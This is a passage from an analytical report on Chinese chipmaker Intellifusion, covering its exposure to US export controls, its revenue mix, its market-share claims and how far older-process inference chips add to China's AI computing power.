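| Subsidiaries' purchases | Some bought US hardware components "in the ordinary course of business" |
| Imports and tariffs | The group bought no raw materials or components from the US |
| Chip development | The group does not rely on US-origin technology in its core research or products |
| Legal risk | Purchases do not appear to involve items subject to the EAR after the relevant restrictions took effect |

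The first two statements could both be true if the subsidiaries bought American-made parts from sellers in China. The third depends on what counts as "core", since a rented server is not part of a chip design. The fourth is the hardest to reconcile with the first, because US-made goods are always subject to the EAR, even when they need no licence. The lawyers may mean only that the subsidiaries did not buy any item after it was restricted.

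On this basis the lawyers call the group's exposure to additional US export control risk "remote". They reviewed company records and found no evidence of violations or attempts to get around the rules. Their conclusion also assumes that the subsidiaries are independent. Intellifusion says the subsidiaries have their own management, budgets and purchasing systems, and may not buy controlled or US-origin technology for the parent's benefit. The filing does not list the items the subsidiaries bought or the companies that used them, so outsiders cannot check whether the separation works.

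### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025, BIS decided to stop treating subsidiaries separately from their listed owners. Its Affiliates Rule automatically extends the Entity List restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners (Federal Register, 2025). Intellifusion's 20% stake in Sichuan Tianfu Intelligent Computing, one of its customers, would not be enough by itself to trigger the restrictions, but they would apply if other listed companies owned another 30%.

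BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year on 10 November 2025, after which it would automatically take effect again unless BIS decided otherwise. Days before the deadline, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The notice gives no reason for the extension or its short length. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the US-China trade truce.

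If the rule returns, Intellifusion's majority-owned subsidiaries will need licences for all US goods, including ordinary servers and parts that others in China can buy without one. The parent's Footnote 4 status will also apply to them, extending the licence requirement to many foreign-made chips. Intellifusion's lawyers expect no material disruption, because the group does not depend on US technology for its core products and has begun to buy processors and software from Chinese suppliers.

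The group's consumer business may be more exposed than this suggests. Bluetooth chips from two suppliers made up about 21% of the group's purchases in 2025, presumably for the earbud and watch modules it sells through a company it acquired in 2024. Intellifusion does not say where those chips come from. If a foreign foundry makes them with American equipment, a majority-owned subsidiary could buy them only if its suppliers obtained licences. Otherwise, it would have to find Chinese-made replacements.

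If BIS extends the suspension again or drops the rule, the subsidiaries can keep buying unrestricted American hardware. The most powerful Nvidia chips would still require a licence, as they do for any customer in China.

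## How much do these chips add to China's AI computing power?

Judging by sales, Intellifusion's chips have added very little to China's AI computing power so far. In 2025 the company sold business customers 23.8 million yuan of AI inference chips and related products, about 1.8% of its total revenue. That figure includes accelerator cards and other devices built around the chips, as well as the chips themselves.

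| Revenue (million yuan) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and related products | 5.0 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| Computing power services | 7.0 | 238.9 | 512.3 |
| Licences for NPU designs | 19.1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Consumer products | 0 | 405.7 | 623.9 |
| City, transport and similar projects | 469.1 | 253.8 | 174.2 |
| Other | 5.8 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Total | 506.0 | 917.4 | 1,339.3 |

Chip sales are growing fast from this small base. The number of customers rose from six in 2024 to 35 in 2025. Only three of the six returned, so 32 of the 35 were new. They spent an average of about 680,000 yuan each. Intellifusion says the new customers have not yet started buying on a large scale because companies take a long time to test an AI chip and build it into their systems. That is plausible, but it means many of them may still be testing the chips. In 2023, licensing earned Intellifusion almost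 four times as much as chips did, but by 2025 it had no licensing customers. The company says this is because they are waiting for its next NPU.

Chips inside Intellifusion's consumer and city products count towards other lines of the table. The transport business, for example, has installed passenger-counting devices on nearly 6,000 buses for one operator. The consumer line is much larger but probably contains few DeepEdge chips. About 93% of it came from 26.6 million modules for earbuds, watches and similar devices, at an average price of 21.7 yuan. A module that cheap is very unlikely to contain a 14-nanometre chip with eight processor cores. A more likely consumer use for the chips is a home hub that a large smart-home company is developing around the DeepEdge10Max and planned to launch in 2026.

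### A rough estimate in TOPS

Intellifusion does not publish how many chips it sells, but the price of the DeepEye box allows a guess. If all 23.8 million yuan had come from 1,000-yuan boxes with a 64-TOPS chip, Intellifusion would have sold 23,800 boxes. Their combined peak would be 1.5 million TOPS, the same as about 770 Nvidia H100 chips. That is almost exactly the threshold at which the November 2026 US rules classify a single data centre's computing power as "significant".

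This guess could be several times too high or too low. A bare chip costs less than a box, so the same revenue could represent more computing power, but accelerator cards and customised products often cost more per TOPS, so it could also represent less. The guess also leaves out the chips in Intellifusion's own products.

Such errors are unlikely to change how Intellifusion compares with Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Huawei rated the first Ascend 910, from 2019, at 512 TOPS. Even at that old rating, 200,000 chips would provide 102 million TOPS, 67 times the estimate for Intellifusion. Some later estimates of Huawei's output were considerably higher than Kessler's.

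Intellifusion's 2026 results do not yet show a surge in sales. Its third-quarter report put revenue for the first nine months at 944 million yuan, roughly the same as a year earlier, though chip sales may have grown within that total. The company is investing in future chips. Research and development spending rose 73% to 513 million yuan, already more than in all of 2025, and the company paid foundries in advance because advanced manufacturing capacity was scarce. The Zhanjiang project is the clearest public example of a large customer choosing a system built on Intellifusion's own cards.

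### The computing power business

In 2025, Intellifusion earned 21 times as much from renting out computing power as from selling chips. Nearly all of the rental income came from one customer, a private digital services company that paid 495 million yuan. The other 16 customers together paid about 17 million. Sichuan Tianfu Intelligent Computing, which Intellifusion partly owns, had paid 87 million in 2024, so its spending on these services must have fallen by at least 80%.

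This revenue is not a measure of demand for DeepEdge10. Customers rent clusters of linked servers for both training and inference, and the long-term contracts typically combine the two. Intellifusion designs its own chips for inference, so the training work most likely runs on other companies' processors. The company also spent at least 192 million yuan in 2024 on servers and related equipment from three outside suppliers. It does not say which processors they contained or how much of the equipment went into the rental business.

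Intellifusion's clusters do include some of its own cards. In one project, it supplied a cluster for a company that develops image-generation models. The cluster included Intellifusion's X6000 and X2000 inference cards, along with software to schedule and monitor the work. The company used the system to manage and deploy models and to review content. But Intellifusion doesn't break down the hardware across all its clusters, so its own chips could have earned anywhere from a very small to a substantial share of the 512 million yuan. A small share is more likely, given the need for training capacity.

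A company that buys Huawei or Nvidia servers and rents them out may help customers use them better, but it adds no chips to China's total supply.

### How a 1% share becomes a "top three" rank

Intellifusion says it ranks among China's top three in "full-scenario AI inference chip-related products and services", with under 1% of the market, and in the NPU-powered part of that industry, with about 1.1%. The rankings come from China Insights Consultancy (CIC), a market research firm that Intellifusion agreed to pay 869,200 yuan for its work on the listing.

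Intellifusion can rank third in the NPU market with a 1.1% share because one company, presumably Huawei, holds 82.2%, about 75 times as much. The other companies split the remaining 17.8%, and most of them have tiny shares.

The 1.1% also cannot refer to chip sales alone. If Intellifusion's 23.8 million yuan in chip sales were 1.1% of the market, the market would be worth only 2.2 billion yuan, far too little for one led by a company of Huawei's size. CIC excluded consumer devices from this ranking, so most of Intellifusion's share probably comes from computing power services.

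The other ranking is harder to explain. CIC valued China's market for AI inference chips and related products and services at 305 billion yuan in 2025. Intellifusion's entire revenue, including earbud modules, would be 0.44% of that, and its chip sales less than 0.01%. Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, had revenue of about 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than twice Intellifusion's revenue for the full year. Intellifusion can be third only if "full-scenario" limits the comparison to companies that, like Intellifusion, serve businesses, consumers and cities.

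The market share figures also conflict. The leader supposedly holds 34.0% and the top two together nearly 80%, but the second-largest company can't have a larger share than the leader, so the two could hold at most 68%. Either one of the figures is wrong or they refer to differently defined markets.

### What outside observers have said

Trade coverage has focused on Intellifusion's products and ambitions. The 2024 articles by Tom's Hardware and Zuhair were mainly about the DeepEye box. *Intellifusion's stealth mission*, a July 2025 DIGITIMES Asia article by Li, covered the launch of the Edge200 chip and the X6000 Mesh card under a headline about putting AI chips in every device by 2030.

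Chen, the company's founder, told Zhang that within five years inference chips would become the core infrastructure through which AI reshapes hardware "from glasses to robots". He called them China's chance of a foothold in the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". He expects data from China's many applications to improve the algorithms, which would then help improve the chips. Intellifusion's experience with buses and cameras gives this argument some support, but Huawei and other large suppliers can also learn from their customers.

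Analysts of China's total chip supply concentrate on much larger processors. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* divides the domestic industry into three camps and examines Huawei's Ascend 950 series and Alibaba's Zhenwu chips in detail. It names three technologies to which China's access is severely constrained:

- advanced logic manufacturing, which makes the processors themselves
- high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit close to the processor and supply it with data quickly
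- CoWoS, a packaging method developed by TSMC that places processors and HBM side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring

According to TrendForce, the gap between demand for computing power and supply is widening as a result. SemiAnalysis also stressed memory, identifying HBM in September 2025 as the main bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend production.

No brokerage or policy study found for this report estimates Intellifusion's contribution to this supply. Studies of national AI capacity usually count data-centre accelerators, so they would leave out a processor in a bus or a parking camera however well it worked.

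### The case for older chips

Most edge devices do not need a frontier chip. A camera that counts passengers runs a small model on a few video streams, and a robot may need a language model with a few billion weights. Chips for these devices can usually use the kind of memory found in phones, so their makers avoid the shortages of HBM and CoWoS. Processing video locally also frees data-centre capacity for work that only data centres can do.

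CIC expects China's inference market to grow about sevenfold between 2025 and 2030, to 2.1 trillion yuan. Even a small share of that would be worth far more than Intellifusion's current chip sales. However, Intellifusion commissioned the forecast for its own listing, so the estimate deserves some caution.

In late 2025, Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, made the more ambitious argument that older processes could also work in data centres if engineers solve the memory problem. He proposed bonding 14-nanometre logic directly to 18-nanometre memory, both of which Chinese factories can make. He projected 120 trillion operations per second, with an efficiency of 2 trillion per watt, and argued that such designs could rival Nvidia's 4-nanometre GPUs.

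If Wei's figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, his design's efficiency would be close to that of Nvidia's B200, which performs about 2.25 trillion operations per second per watt. But the B200 is much larger, and matching its peak speed would take about 19 of Wei's chips. Wei's figures are also projections for a design, whereas the B200 is already on sale. Intellifusion's planned near-memory chips follow the same principle as Wei's, so a working product from any company using it would make Intellifusion's plans more credible.

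Other Chinese designers are trying to get more from older processes. Dongfang Suanxin has its DF1000, and Perfect Pitch Technology (芯感未来), a start-up founded in August 2025, plans a data-centre system that relies on SRAM, the very fast memory inside a processor. In DeepTech's *瞄准提速50倍的推理芯片，两位95后博士带领百人团队，用AI改写智能底座* (2026), the start-up's founders say they want to speed up decode and rely on China's mature chip factories, electricity supply and open models.

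SRAM takes up so much space that each chip can hold only a small part of a large model. The American company Groq built its first inference chip on a 14-nanometre process with 230 megabytes of SRAM. Storing a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take at least 305 of these chips. Even so, Groq's systems became known for generating text faster than GPUs, which is evidence that chips made on an older process can perform well at this task.

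Perfect Pitch's founders reply that extra chips need not make each token more expensive. Their argument comes down to a simple relation:

cost per token ∝ (N × c) ÷ (N × b × u) = c ÷ (b × u)

N is the number of chips, c the cost of one chip, b its memory bandwidth and u the share of that bandwidth the system uses. N cancels out because twice as many chips cost twice as much but produce twice as many tokens. This holds only if u stays the same as the cluster grows. Chips in a larger cluster tend to spend more time waiting for data from one another, so u falls and the cost per token rises. Anyone who tried to match a modern GPU with large numbers of X6000 cards would face the same problem.

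### The limits

The chips' clearest gap is in training, where Intellifusion has chosen not to compete. They could free some of China's better processors for training by taking over simple inference, but at current volumes the effect would be negligible.

Older silicon also uses more manufacturing capacity for the same peak speed. Matching one H100 takes about 124 of the 16-TOPS DeepEdge10 chips. If each die were one square centimetre, as in the earlier example, a wafer with 524 working dies would match the peak speed of about four H100s. A wafer of the same size holds around 60 H100 dies. Intellifusion does not publish its die area, so the true ratio could be quite different, but the disadvantage is almost certainly large.

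Because 14- and 7-nanometre production share much of their equipment, Intellifusion may reserve capacity that a foundry would otherwise have used for Huawei's chips. China would then gain some edge processors but lose some data-centre ones. Intellifusion's chips add most to China's computing power when they come from lines that nobody could readily upgrade. The company's advance payments suggest that the capacity it wants is in demand.

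Energy use is a further handicap in data centres. Without power figures for DeepEdge10, the closest comparison is Nvidia's 12-nanometre Xavier, which uses roughly 30 watts to deliver 30 TOPS. At that efficiency, matching the peak performance of one H100 would take about two kilowatts, while the H100 itself uses at most 700 watts. China's large electricity supply makes this less of a constraint, but the extra power and cooling still cost money. Stacked memory would save some of the energy used to move data, but the arithmetic would still run on older transistors.

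Buyers also have alternatives at the edge, where Intellifusion's case is strongest. Axera (爱芯元智), a Chinese rival, announced on its half-year results call in August 2026 that it had taped out a new high-bandwidth chip. Customers will be able to link two or four to run full-size large models at the edge. Axera also promises compatibility with mainstream models, so Intellifusion cannot rely on software support alone to stand out. If customers choose between two Chinese chips of similar quality, a sale for Intellifusion may replace one for Axera, with little effect on China's self-sufficiency.
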